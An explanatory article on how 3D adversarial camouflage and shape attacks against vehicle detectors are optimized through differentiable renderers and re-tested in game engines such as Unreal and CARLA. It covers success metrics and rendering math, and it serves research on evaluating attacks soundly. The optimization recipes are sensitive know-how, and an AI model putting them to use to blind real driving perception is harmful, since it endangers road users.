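# Differentiable Renderers and Photorealistic Engines in the Evaluation of 3D Adversarial Attacks

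## The attack, the two renderers and the re-rendering test

An object detector is a neural network that takes a photograph and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "car" and a confidence between 0 and 1. Driving software uses detectors to find vehicles and pedestrians. An adversarial texture is a surface pattern that an attacker computes to make a vision model miss or mislabel the object carrying it, such as a car with the pattern on its bodywork. An adversarial shape has the same effect but works through small changes to the object's surface. Researchers usually compute these attacks on a 3D model instead of a real car, and they draw the model with a program called a renderer. The choice of renderer affects how strong the attack appears to be.

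The 3D model has two parts, a mesh and a texture. The mesh stores the surface as flat triangles. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the Audi e-tron, a model that many vehicle studies share, with 23,145 triangles. The texture is a flat image that holds the colors, and a UV map assigns each point on the mesh to a point in that image. A renderer R computes a picture from the mesh, the texture t, a camera (position, direction and field of view) and light, so image = R(mesh, t, camera, light).

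### One attack from start to finish

The attacker looks for the texture that makes the detector's score for the car as low as possible:

t* = argmin over t of D(R(mesh, t, camera, light))

Here D is the score that the detector gives the car. *FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), which presents a full-body vehicle camouflage, followed this recipe in a way that later work copied. It used 12,500 training images of a car in CARLA, an open driving simulator that runs on the Unreal game engine, each paired with the camera position that produced it. The texture began as random noise.

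At each step of the loop, a segmentation network cut the car out of the CARLA image and left a mask. Neural Renderer, a program that draws a mesh and returns gradients, drew the same car from the same camera position with the current texture. The attack then pasted this drawing into the CARLA background through the mask (compositing) and passed the result to YOLOv3, a widely used detector from 2018. The loss combined three quantities from the detector's output: the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, the confidence that the box held any object, and the probability of the label "car". A further term penalized abrupt color changes between neighboring pixels.

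The attack then worked backward from the loss to compute its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each texture value rose slightly. The optimizer moved every texture value a little in the direction that lowered the loss, then repeated the process with new images for five passes through the training set. The final texture, saved as an image file, was tested on detectors that had played no part in the optimization. On YOLOv5, the rate of correct detections fell from 92.07% for the plain car to 32.07% for the car with the optimized texture. The pattern was also printed and stuck on a toy car.

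YOLOv3 was the surrogate model, whose gradients were used to optimize the texture, and YOLOv5 was a victim model, on which the finished attack was evaluated. The same network can fill both roles. The method can also target models other than detectors. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the same R(mesh, texture; camera) to attack a driving model that answers in text.

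A texture that fools the detector from one camera position usually fails from another. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Instead of one image, the attacker optimizes the average over many random ones:

t* = argmin over t of E[D(R(mesh, t, camera, light))], with camera and light drawn at random

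The average has no closed form, so each step estimates it from a sample of renderings. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 renderings, with at least eight new poses in each. They attacked an image classifier, which gives a whole picture one label, and made 200 textures for ten objects, each aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label. Over 100 random poses per texture, the classifier returned the chosen label 83.4% of the time on average. They also photographed two 3D-printed objects 100 times each. The classifier labeled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and the baseball "espresso" in 59, as intended.

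The same rendering process that supplied the gradients also produced the simulated poses behind the 83.4%. EOT protects a texture against variation that the attacker samples, and the attacker can sample only what the renderer can produce, plus any random noise and color error added to it. For example, if R never renders reflections on the hood, sampling more random cameras won't add them.

### Why the attack and the test use different renderers

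Gradient descent needs the derivative of the detector's score with respect to every texture value. By the chain rule this splits into two factors:

∂D/∂t = ∂D/∂image × ∂image/∂t

Routine backpropagation through the detector gives ∂D/∂image, but ∂image/∂t has to come from the renderer. A differentiable renderer computes it exactly or approximately. When only the texture varies, this derivative can be simple. Athalye and colleagues note that once pose and lighting are fixed, a basic renderer makes each pixel a weighted sum of texture values plus a constant. They therefore modified an existing renderer to output which texture points landed on which pixels, and differentiated that sum.

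Game engines such as Unreal and Unity output only the finished frame. They render on graphics hardware as fast as possible and do not keep the record of operations needed to compute a gradient. In principle, an attacker could estimate the gradient by changing one texture value at a time, rendering again, and measuring the change in the score. But the texture that Phute and colleagues optimized in *ALLUDE* has 2,048 by 2,048 points with three color values each, or about 12.6 million values. At sixty frames a second, estimating one gradient for one view would take nearly two and a half days.

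Early attackers worked around the lack of gradients from the engine. *R-PGA* (2026) describes two attempts, one that trained a neural network to imitate the rendering and one that searched for patterns directly with a genetic algorithm. Most later work switched to differentiable renderers and gave up some of the engines' features. *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) describes a long-standing divide between the two kinds of software. Unreal and the simulators built on it offer weather, moving traffic and realistic light but no gradients, while programs such as PyTorch3D and Mitsuba return gradients but lack simulation features and complex weather.

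Researchers commonly optimize an attack in a differentiable renderer and test it in a photorealistic engine. Hull, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RenderBender*, a survey of 28 papers, found attackers testing their finished work in CARLA, Unity and the 3D modeling program Blender. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) optimizes a texture on YOLOv3 through a differentiable renderer, then applies it to the car in CARLA and photographs the car from eight elevation angles, every two degrees around the full circle.

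The renderer through which the attacker computed the texture is the optimization renderer. The one that draws the images for scoring is the test renderer, and it can be the same program. Wang and colleagues ran one of their multi-view tests on images straight from Neural Renderer, with a plain background. A re-rendering test uses a test renderer that played no part in the optimization: the researcher takes the unchanged attack, draws it there, and scores the victim model again. The natural summary is a ratio:

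retained success = success in the test renderer ÷ success in the optimization renderer

Both success rates must come from the same attacks, victim model and metric. An attack that succeeds on 90% of images in PyTorch3D and 45% in Unreal has a retention ratio of 0.50. The ratio should be reported with both success rates, because a weak attack can have a higher ratio than a strong one. An attack that drops from 20% to 18% retains 0.90, while one that drops from 95% to 60% retains only 0.63 but still succeeds more than three times as often in the test renderer.

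### Counting successes

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images in which the attack achieves its goal, here making the detector miss or mislabel the car. Papers differ in which images they count. Wang and colleagues count only objects that the detector found before the attack, as do Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*. Other work counts every frame in which the detector fails to find the target. Phute and colleagues criticize this method in *ALLUDE* because it assumes the detector would have found the object every time without the attack.

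Average precision at 0.5 (AP@0.5) measures the detector's accuracy, so a lower value means a stronger attack. A predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true box, the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is at least 0.5. All predicted boxes are ranked by confidence. At each point down the ranking, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. mAP@50 is the mean of AP@0.5 over object classes, so the two are equal when there is only one class.

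A hypothetical example shows how much these measures can differ. Both renderers draw the same 100 views of one car. Because the engine's scenes are darker, the detector misses the car in 30 of the engine's views even without camouflage. It finds the camouflaged car only in views where it also finds the unpainted one, and it produces no false boxes, so AP equals recall.

| | Optimization renderer | Game engine |
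|---|---|---|
| Plain car found | 100 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Camouflaged car found | 40 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| ASR over all images | 60% | 65% |
| ASR where the plain car was found | 60% | 50% |
| AP@0.5, plain car | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| AP@0.5, camouflaged car | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The attack's retained success in the engine was 1.08 when counted over all images, an apparent improvement, but 0.83 when counted only over cars that the detector could find without the camouflage. Raw AP for the camouflaged car is also misleading, since the engine's 0.35 looks like a stronger attack than the differentiable renderer's 0.40. Dividing by the plain car's score corrects this. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of physical attacks inside CARLA, defines success as 1 minus the ratio of the attacked score to the clean score. Here that gives 0.60 in the differentiable renderer and 0.50 in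 the engine, in agreement with the stricter ASR. The same formula makes it possible to calculate retained success for a study that reports only AP.

Detectors often miss objects that have not been attacked. *RAUCA* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) tested vehicle camouflage in CARLA under sixteen combinations of sun height and fog, and YOLOv3 reached an AP@0.5 of only 0.70 on the unmodified car. *ALLUDE* (Phute and colleagues) drew 100 random configurations of object, weather, camera path, detector and attack method, and in 14 of them the detector never found the unattacked object. The looser ASR would have counted those 14 as successful attacks, even though the texture had no effect.

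False boxes are a second reason ASR and AP can differ. Suppose that in the engine the detector also draws 35 boxes on shadows and signs, all with higher confidence than its 35 correct ones. Under the interpolated formula that detection benchmarks use, AP for the camouflaged car falls from 0.35 to 0.175. ASR doesn't change, because the detector misses the same cars as before. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticize both metrics for a related problem. When an attack on a pedestrian detector merely shrinks the box or breaks it into fragments, no box passes the 0.5 threshold and the attack counts as a success, although a car would presumably still brake. Their stricter measure counts a pedestrian as hidden only when no predicted box touches the true one.

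### Four changes at once

More than the renderer usually changes between the optimization and the published test. The victim model, the viewpoints and the weather often change too, and each can change the score substantially by itself.

*RAUCA* shows how much an attack's measured effect can depend on the victim detector, even when the renderer stays the same. Zhou and colleagues optimized their texture on YOLOv3 and tested it on six detectors using the same CARLA images. AP@0.5 fell from 0.70 to 0.304 on YOLOv3, a drop of 57%, and from 0.899 to 0.611 on YOLOX, a drop of 32%.

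*ALLUDE* reports a large effect of viewpoint. Phute and colleagues optimized a texture against DETR, a transformer-based detector, for a stationary raised camera at noon in clear weather. The attack succeeded completely in that view, where DETR's mAP@50 was 0.00. When the camera circled at twenty to thirty meters, with the same texture and weather, DETR's mAP@50 was 0.95.

Weather can strengthen or weaken an attack. In the same experiments, DETR detected a car with the FCA texture every time at noon (1.00) and never at dusk (0.00), while it always detected the plain car in both conditions. A random noise texture scored 0.10 at dusk, so most of the drop there needed no adversarial optimization. This is a good reason to test a noise texture as a control alongside the plain car, as Lian and colleagues also do.

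Wang and colleagues optimized the FCA texture on YOLOv3 through Neural Renderer. Phute and colleagues rendered it in Unreal Engine 5.7 and tested it on DETR, where it failed at noon. The change of renderer may have made the texture ineffective, or it may never have worked on DETR. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it has no score for the texture on DETR in Neural Renderer.

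To isolate the renderer's effect, a test must hold the victim model, viewpoint and weather fixed. The researcher has to render the same texture from the same camera positions in both programs, do the same for the plain car, and feed all the images to the same detector. The surrogate is the cleanest choice of victim, because a test can't show much of a drop in attack success if the texture barely affects the victim in either program. The weather has to be a condition that both programs can render, usually clear daylight. If the simple renderer has no fog, a foggy score from Unreal reflects the change in weather as well as the change in renderer.

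Two studies come close to the re-rendering test, but neither measures retained success. Lian and colleagues rank 23 attacks fairly across 48 detectors by using the same camera, weather and sun positions throughout, but they render everything in CARLA, so the ranking doesn't measure how much success each attack lost in moving there from its optimization renderer. Zhou and colleagues vary the optimization renderer and keep the test fixed. They use YOLOv3 as both surrogate and victim, train on images in many weathers, and score the textures in CARLA. A texture made with plain Neural Renderer left the car's AP@0.5 at 0.64, while one made with their corrected version lowered it to 0.30. This comparison isolates how useful each renderer is for building an attack, but measuring either texture's retained success would also require scoring it in the renderer that produced it.

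## How differentiable renderers produce images and gradients

Game engines and most differentiable renderers draw a mesh by rasterization. For every pixel, the program finds the triangle that the camera sees there and computes that triangle's color at that point. The steps are:

1. Multiply every vertex by the camera matrices, which gives it a position on the screen and a depth.
2. For each pixel, find the triangles that cover the pixel's center.
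3. If there are several, keep the one nearest the camera (the depth test).
4. Express the pixel center as a weighted mix of the triangle's three corners. The weights, called barycentric coordinates, add up to 1. The renderer uses them to blend whatever the corners store, such as their positions in the texture image.
5. Look up the texture at the blended position and multiply the color by the light on the surface.

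Kato, Beker and colleagues (2020) point out in their survey *Differentiable Rendering* that all these operations are differentiable except the choice of triangle in steps 2 and 3. That choice returns a triangle's index, which has no derivative.

### The jump at a triangle's edge

Suppose a white triangle on a black background has a vertical right edge at horizontal position 10.3, and the next pixel has its center at 10.5. That pixel is black. Moving the edge to 10.4 leaves it black, so the derivative of the pixel's color with respect to the edge's position is zero. At 10.5 the pixel abruptly turns white and the derivative does not exist. Past 10.5 the derivative is zero again. Gradient descent from 10.3 would therefore not move the edge, even though a shift of a fifth of a pixel would change the image. *Augmenting differentiable physics with randomized smoothing* (2022) likewise describes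 the gradients of rasterization and depth selection as zero almost everywhere and undefined elsewhere.

Ravi, Reizenstein and colleagues (2020) note in *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D* that a pixel also switches color abruptly when a change in depth puts one triangle in front of another.

Ordinary differentiation captures some effects of shape. Moving a vertex tilts the surrounding surface and shifts the texture on it, and both change a pixel's color smoothly. However, ordinary differentiation does not capture changes in which triangle a pixel shows, which matter most along the object's outline and where one part of the object hides another.

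### Neural Mesh Renderer: a normal image with a substitute gradient

*Neural 3D Mesh Renderer* (Kato, Ushiku and Harada, 2017) introduced a program that draws the same image as a standard rasterizer but replaces the derivative in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. The FCA camouflage used this program under its shorter name, Neural Renderer.

Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.2 and lies just outside a triangle of brightness 0.9. If moving one of the triangle's vertices 2 pixels to the right would bring an edge to the pixel's center, the pixel would jump to 0.9. The renderer treats this jump as a gradual change over the 2 pixels and uses the slope, (0.9 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.35 per pixel, as the derivative. It does this only if a brighter pixel would lower the loss. Otherwise, it sets the derivative to zero, because moving the vertex closer to the pixel wouldn't help. For a pixel inside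 the triangle, it computes one slope for leftward movement and one for rightward movement and adds them. It handles vertical movement the same way.

Kato and colleagues considered drawing the ramp in the image but decided against it, because the triangle's color would then leak outside its edges.

The drawback is that the gradient corresponds to a different image from the one the program renders. Laine, Hellsten and colleagues (2020) criticize this mismatch in *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering*. According to the 2020 survey, the developers later replaced the gradient rule with one that needs less computation and uses only neighboring pixels, so two attacks that cite Neural Mesh Renderer may have used different shape gradients.

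### Soft Rasterizer: a blurred image with its own gradient

Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Soft Rasterizer*, changed the picture instead. A standard rasterizer gives a triangle a coverage of 1 if it contains the pixel's center and 0 if it doesn't. Soft rasterization replaces this with a smooth curve:

coverage = sigmoid(± d² / σ), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here d is the distance from the pixel to the triangle's nearest edge, the sign is positive inside the triangle and negative outside, and σ sets the width of the blur. With the default σ of 0.0001, a pixel inside the triangle with d² = 0.0001 has a coverage of sigmoid(1), or about 0.73.

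| Signed d² | Hard coverage | Soft coverage, σ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.0005 (inside) | 1 | 0.993 |
| +0.0001 (inside) | 1 | 0.731 |
| −0.0001 (outside) | 0 | 0.269 |
| −0.0005 (outside) | 0 | 0.007 |

The PyTorch3D library uses the same formula and measures distance in screen units that run from −1 to 1 across a square image. A d² of 0.0001 means a distance of 0.01, which is 1.3 pixels in an image 256 pixels wide and 3.2 pixels in one 640 pixels wide. The same σ therefore blurs more pixels at higher resolution.

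The depth test also needs softening. Instead of keeping only the nearest triangle, Soft Rasterizer averages the colors of all triangles at the pixel, with weights

w_j = D_j · exp(z_j / γ) / (Σ_k D_k · exp(z_k / γ) + exp(ε / γ))

where D_j is the coverage of triangle j, z_j is a depth value that is larger for closer triangles, γ (gamma) controls how sharply the nearest triangle wins, and the small constant ε gives the background a share. As σ and γ shrink toward zero, the result approaches the ordinary hard image.

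With the default γ of 0.0001, the nearest triangle usually supplies almost all of a pixel's color. PyTorch3D's default depth range runs from 1 to 100 scene units. If a scene unit is a meter and a triangle with coverage 0.73 lies 1 centimeter in front of one with full coverage, the front triangle supplies about two thirds of the color and the back one a third. At 10 centimeters, the back triangle's share drops below 0.01%. Depth blending therefore mostly affects closely spaced surfaces, such as trim mounted over a body panel.

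### What happens to the 0.73

It would be natural to assume that the pixel in the example comes out as 73% car and 27% background. In PyTorch3D this depends on what the attacker does with the output. Suppose only one triangle lies at the pixel. Its coverage appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the weight, and it cancels. In PyTorch3D's blending code, the color comes out as

(0.73 × car + 10⁻¹⁰ × background) / (0.73 + 10⁻¹⁰)

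which is the car's color to many decimal places. The 0.73 appears only in a fourth channel, alpha, which stores opacity.

Suppose the car has brightness 0.2 and the street behind it 0.8. At a pixel where alpha is 0.73, using alpha to paste the car into the street gives 0.73 × 0.2 + 0.27 × 0.8 = 0.36. Using only the color channels with an ordinary mask gives 0.2, as a hard rasterizer would. With the blur on, the color channels also contain the car's full color slightly outside its true outline, so a loose mask would make the pasted car slightly larger.

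The cancellation also affects gradients. In a feature request for PyTorch3D, the GitHub user monniert explained that the blending removes the color's dependence on coverage, and hence on vertex positions, so fitting a shape from color alone fails. A shape attack that ignores alpha would receive almost no gradient from the car's outline against a distant background.

### PyTorch3D's settings

PyTorch3D splits rendering between a rasterizer, which finds the triangles near each pixel, and a shader, which computes the pixel's color from them. Soft Rasterizer lets every triangle at a pixel contribute, while PyTorch3D keeps only the nearest K, which makes rendering faster. Ravi and colleagues report that this did not hurt their results in predicting 3D shapes.

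Two rasterizer settings matter most for the image. The blur radius determines how far outside a triangle's edge the rasterizer still assigns the triangle to a pixel, and "faces per pixel" is K. According to PyTorch3D's documentation, the defaults are a blur radius of 0 and one face per pixel, which produce a hard color image with sharp edges and no blending in depth. The shader also affects alpha, because the hard blending function sets it to 1 wherever there is a triangle, while the soft functions compute it from σ. If a paper reports only "we used PyTorch3D", readers can't tell whether its images looked ordinary or slightly translucent.

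On a detailed mesh, these settings can combine to make a solid object look transparent. The Audi e-tron mesh has 23,145 triangles. Suppose it is drawn 300 pixels wide and 120 high in a 640-pixel image. If about half the triangles face the camera, each covers roughly three pixels, and no point inside a triangle that small lies more than about a pixel from an edge. Each triangle's coverage is therefore barely above 0.5, so with one face per pixel and soft alpha, the car body renders as about half transparent. With ten overlapping triangles per pixel, each covering about half, alpha would be 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 0.999, and the car would look solid again. To include that many triangles, the attacker has to raise both K, the number of faces per pixel, and the blur radius.

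### nvdiffrast: hard surfaces with smoothed outlines

NVIDIA's nvdiffrast library keeps the ordinary rasterizer and adds a smoothing step at the end. After coloring every pixel, it finds neighboring pixels that show different triangles. If an outline edge passes between their centers, it mixes the two colors according to where the edge crosses.

For example, pixel A is white and belongs to the car, and pixel B is black and belongs to the background. The car's edge crosses the line between their centers 0.2 pixels past the midpoint, on B's side. The program mixes 20% of A into B, which gives B a brightness of 0.2. If the edge moves another 0.1 pixels toward B's center, B's brightness rises to 0.3. The image now changes smoothly with the shape, and the derivative, 1.0 per pixel, matches the change in the drawn image. The smoothing barely alters the image, and its real purpose, according to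 NVIDIA's manual, is to supply gradients for vertex positions.

The program handles very small triangles poorly. It stores one triangle per pixel, so it misses an outline if the triangle that forms it covers no pixel center. Laine and colleagues tested this by recovering the shape and colors of a cube from tiny images. The optimization still found the cube at 4 by 4 pixels, where the average triangle covered about half a pixel, but failed at 2 by 2. About a quarter of the 4 by 4 runs ended in a mesh that had folded through itself, and Laine and colleagues left those runs out of their averages. The Audi is a harder case because it has around eight visible triangles per pixel when it is 60 pixels wide and 24 high, so the program would miss much of its outline.

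Soft Rasterizer can pass gradients to triangles that the camera can't see. The paper presents this as a strength because it helps when an object has to turn a long way to match a target picture. Laine and colleagues disagree, holding that a surface with no effect on the image should receive a gradient of exactly zero. Their view seems right for attacks, because a gradient on a hidden panel comes from the slight transparency of the soft image, and an engine that draws solid surfaces would not show a change to that panel.

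### Mitsuba 3: averaging rays of light

The research renderer Mitsuba 3 uses ray tracing, whereas PyTorch3D uses rasterization, as Thacker (2022) reported at Mitsuba 3's release. Mitsuba 3 sends many random rays through each pixel, follows them to surfaces and on to the lights or other surfaces, and averages the brightness they return. This captures shadows and reflections but produces random noise, which decreases with more rays.

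A ray tracer averages many rays per pixel, so the pixel's brightness changes smoothly even at an edge. If a white object on a black background covers 30% of a pixel, about 30% of the rays hit it and the brightness is about 0.3. Moving the edge outward by a tenth of a pixel raises the brightness to about 0.4. But each ray either hits or misses the object, so differentiating ray by ray gives a zero gradient for the edge's movement, just as in rasterization. A ray tracer has to estimate the edge's contribution to the gradient separately.

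Mitsuba's tutorial *Projective sampling integrators* shows how the program computes gradients. Mitsuba splits the derivative into three parts: smooth changes in color, outlines that the camera sees directly, and outlines that matter indirectly, such as the edge of a shadow. The hard part is finding light paths that graze an edge. In *Projective Sampling for Differentiable Rendering of Geometry*, Zhang, Roussel and Jakob take light paths from ordinary rendering, project them onto nearby outlines, and use the projected paths to guide the search for grazing ones.

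To check its derivative estimates, the tutorial also rotates a curved wire slightly in each direction, renders the shadows both times with about 4.3 billion samples in total, and treats the difference as the true derivative. The guided estimate comes close with a small fraction of those samples, while the unguided estimate is far off. The tutorial then bends the wire until its two shadows form a moon and a star.

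Ray tracers have seen limited use in attacks because they are slow. The 2020 survey reported that one ray-tracing method that handles outlines takes between a few seconds and tens of seconds to compute the gradient for one image. FCA's training makes five passes over 12,500 images, so it needs 62,500 image gradients, which would take about a week at 10 seconds each. Texture attacks take less time because they can skip the outline terms, and hardware has improved since 2020.

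### Errors in the image and errors in the gradient

Differentiable renderers can produce two kinds of error. An image error is a difference between the optimization renderer's image and the test renderer's image of the same scene. A gradient error is a difference between the derivative a renderer returns and the true derivative of its own image.

| Renderer | Image at an edge | Gradient at an edge |
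|---|---|---|
| Neural Mesh Renderer | Hard and jagged | Substitute that does not match the image |
| Soft Rasterizer | Blurred, partly transparent | Matches the blurred image |
| PyTorch3D, hard settings | Hard and jagged | Zero |
| nvdiffrast | Hard, with outlines smoothed across about a pixel | Matches the smoothed image, except at outlines it misses |
| Mitsuba 3 | Average over the pixel, with noise | Sampled estimate, with noise |

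A gradient error can make the optimizer settle for a weaker texture or shape, but the attack's measured success rate is still correct for that renderer, because scoring a finished attack means rendering images and running the detector on them, which uses no gradients. An image error can make the success rate misleading. The attack may rely on something that appears only in the optimization renderer's images, in which case its effect will shrink or vanish in the test renderer.

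*Learning to Rasterize Differentiably* (2022) argues that the difference between soft and hard images hardly matters if the soft renderer leads the optimizer to the same solution as the hard one would. This argument suits reconstruction, where the optimizer tries to match a reference picture and there is a correct answer. An adversarial attack has no reference picture. Many textures can lower a detector's score, and the best one in a blurred picture may not be the best one in a sharp picture. *Augmenting differentiable physics with randomized smoothing* makes the related point that the optimizer should gradually reduce the smoothing in order to solve the original problem.

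To measure the effect of the blur, a researcher can redraw the finished attack in the same program with the blur radius at 0, one face per pixel and hard blending, then score the detector again. Any drop in the attack's success comes from the soft edges, because the light, texture, camera and victim model have not changed. The test requires one extra round of rendering.

### Why texture gradients are exact

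When the geometry and camera are fixed, the choice of triangle in steps 2 and 3 is fixed too, so the part of rasterization that has no derivative no longer has to be differentiated. Athalye and colleagues differentiated the remaining part, a weighted sum of texture values plus a constant.

The gradient of that sum is exact because the pixel value is linear in the texture values. Suppose a pixel falls between four texture points with values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the renderer blends them with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to get 0.40. Neural Mesh Renderer then multiplies this by a light factor, which is the ambient light plus the directional light times the cosine of its angle of incidence. With both lights at 0.5 and a cosine of 0.6, the factor is 0.8 and the pixel value is 0.32. The derivative with respect to the first texture value is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so raising that value from 0.2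 to 0.3 raises the pixel value by exactly 0.032.

This holds for simple diffuse shading, where a surface scatters light equally in all directions. It also holds with a white highlight that does not depend on the paint color, since the highlight just adds to the constant. The image stops being a linear function of the texture when light bounces from one part of the car to another, because the light picks up the paint color at each bounce and the pixel then depends on products of texture values. A ray tracer can still differentiate those products.

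Neural Mesh Renderer's substitute gradient, the most criticized part of the program, applies only to vertices, so it does not affect a pure texture attack like FCA. Errors in the rendered image can still weaken such an attack, especially the omission of light that simple shading does not model.

Soft edges can still matter in a texture attack, at outlines and at seams between triangles, and they cover a larger share of smaller objects. With σ = 0.0001 in a 640-pixel image, coverage reaches 0.99 only about 7 pixels inside an edge. Ignoring seams, about 15% of a solid 300 by 120 pixel rectangle lies closer to the outline than that, compared with about two thirds of a 60 by 24 pixel rectangle. If the attacker composites with soft alpha, a distant car is therefore partly transparent over most of its surface, and the attack optimizes the texture on a washed-out rendering of the car.

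### What published texture attacks used

The best-known vehicle attacks did not use soft edges. FCA used Neural Mesh Renderer, which draws hard-edged images and has no σ to set, and RAUCA built its corrected renderer on it. Athalye and colleagues used a conventional renderer. Blurred triangles therefore cannot explain the difference between the optimization renderer and a game engine for these attacks.

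It is less clear whether attacks made with PyTorch3D used soft or hard rasterization. Hull and colleagues list two works that produced textures and meshes in PyTorch3D and then tested them in Blender or Unity, but their survey does not compare blur radius, faces per pixel or blending function. With the library's default settings, the color images would have been hard-rasterized.

Some recent work does use soft rasterization. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model*, optimize vehicle camouflage through a renderer with sigmoid edges and probabilistic blending in depth. They train on images from CARLA and paste the car in with a mask m:

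adversarial image = m × rendered car + (1 − m) × original image

If m is a hard mask that follows the car's true outline, it cuts away the blurred fringe outside the car. Any transparency inside the outline would remain, and its amount would depend on σ and on how many triangles the renderer blends at each pixel.

*DTA* (2022) instead avoids rasterization during the attack. It trains a neural network to predict how a photorealistic engine would draw a car with a given texture, and takes the gradient from that network. The gradient is exact for the network's output, but that output differs from the engine's image wherever the network has learned the engine's behavior imperfectly.

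### Why shape attacks depend more on the approximations

Optimizing an adversarial shape moves the vertices, so the triangle chosen for a pixel can change. When it does, the renderers' different gradients at outlines affect the result.

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, ignored the problem on purpose. They argue that for infinitesimal movements the changes in visibility can be left out, and they differentiate only through the surface's direction:

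vertex movement → surface direction → shading → classifier's score

Diffuse brightness is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the incoming light and the surface's perpendicular, so tilting a surface from 45 to 50 degrees darkens it by about 9%. The attack combines many such changes. In one example, it altered a jaguar's shape so that a classifier labeled it "cat" from one side and "dog" from another. The method is fast and needs little memory, but the optimizer gets no information about how the object's outline shifts when the vertices move. The attack also relies heavily on its light model, which assumes matte surfaces, distant lights and no light bouncing between surfaces. In an engine with a different mix of direct and ambient light, the same tilt would darken the surface by a different amount.

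In *MeshAdv*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018) used Neural Mesh Renderer, which supplies a gradient for outlines as well as shading. They took 3D models from seven object classes, with 72 combinations of camera and light for each, and kept only combinations in which the classifiers, DenseNet and Inception-v3, recognized every unmodified object. Then they moved the vertices to make the classifier give each of the six wrong labels in turn, with a penalty that kept neighboring vertices moving together. Averaged over the target labels, the shape attack succeeded 100% of the time on DenseNet and 99.8% on Inception-v3. When they changed only the color of each triangle, the rates were 99.8% and 100%.

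The substitute gradient was evidently good enough to find a successful shape almost every time, at least when the attacker knew the exact camera and light. Any gradient error may still have moved the shapes more than necessary, making the changes easier to notice. All of these success rates were measured in the renderer used to optimize the shapes, so they can't be used to detect errors in that renderer's images. Detecting those errors requires rendering the altered shapes in another renderer, as Xiao and colleagues also did.

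Soft rasterization poses another risk when an attack optimizes shape. At σ = 0.0001 in a 640-pixel image, moving an edge by one pixel noticeably changes opacity several pixels away. An optimizer could lower the detector's score by making many such small changes along the outline. A hard renderer would show each one as either a whole pixel switching color or no change.

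## Lighting and compositing

A differentiable renderer that draws hard-edged triangles, as FCA's did, still lights the car differently from a game engine, and the car is also added to the street scene differently.

### The light that the simple formula leaves out

Written as a formula, the shading in Neural Mesh Renderer is

I = t × (l_a + l_d × max(0, n·d))

Here t is the texture's color, l_a the ambient light, l_d the directional light from one distant source like the sun, and n·d the cosine of the angle between the surface normal n and the direction d toward that source. The formula does not model shadows. Kato and colleagues point out that gradients also flow to the strength and direction of the light, so an attacker can optimize them or vary them at random.

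The formula works only if t is the color of the paint alone. *R-PGA* shows how this condition can fail when the 3D model is reconstructed from photographs. Standard reconstruction stores paint color and lighting together, so the texture changes with the viewing angle and the optimization becomes unstable.

Computer graphics has a general description of light at a surface, the rendering equation:

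L_o(x, o) = L_e(x, o) + ∫ f(x, i, o) × L_i(x, i) × (n·i) di

L_o is the light that leaves point x in direction o, toward the camera. L_e is light the surface emits, as a headlight does. The integral adds up the light arriving from every direction i in the hemisphere above the surface. L_i is the amount arriving from direction i, n·i is the cosine again, and f describes how much of that light the material sends toward the camera. L_i is hard to compute because the light from most directions comes from other surfaces, where the same equation applies.

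The simple formula follows from this one under a few assumptions. The paint gives off no light, so L_e is zero. It is perfectly matte, so f is t/π in every direction. The incoming light is a constant l_a from every direction, plus one sun. The cosine integrates to π over the hemisphere, which cancels the 1/π and leaves t × l_a. The sun adds t × l_d × (n·d), with its own factor of π absorbed into l_d. The simple formula is therefore exact for a matte object with no hollows, alone under uniform ambient light and one sun, which is far from the situation of a car on a street.

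| Effect | Ambient plus directional light | Unreal Engine |
|---|---|---|
| Cast shadows | None, not even from the car's own mirrors | Buildings, trees and the car itself block the sun |
| Light from the sky | One constant from all directions | Depends on how much sky the surface faces |
| Reflections | None (some renderers add a white highlight) | Glossy paint mirrors the sky and street |
| Light bounced between objects | None | Lumen in Unreal 5, cruder methods in Unreal 4 |
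| Fog | None | Fades distant surfaces toward the fog's color |
| Exposure | None | Scales the whole frame according to its brightness |
| Tone mapping | None, values above 1 are cut off | Compresses bright values along a curve |

Lumen, Unreal 5's system for indirect light, traces a limited number of rays through a simplified copy of the scene and reuses results from earlier frames. Unreal therefore also approximates the integral, but it keeps much more of it. *UnDREAM* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for computing attacks with Unreal in the loop, lists CARLA as running on Unreal 4.26, which lacks Lumen. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes CARLA's lighting controls at that time, which include a diffuse sky light and ambient occlusion, which darkens corners and creases. More recent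 CARLA content targets Unreal 5.5, and Phute and colleagues moved it to 5.7 for *ALLUDE*. Two papers that both report tests in CARLA may therefore have used quite different indirect light.

Fog, exposure and tone mapping lie outside the rendering equation, which assumes clear air and stops at the light reaching the camera. For even fog the usual model is

pixel = T × surface + (1 − T) × fog color, with T = e^(−density × distance)

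At a density of 0.03 per meter and a distance of 40 meters, the transmittance T is 0.30, so two texture points with brightness 0.2 and 0.8 differ by 0.18 instead of 0.6.

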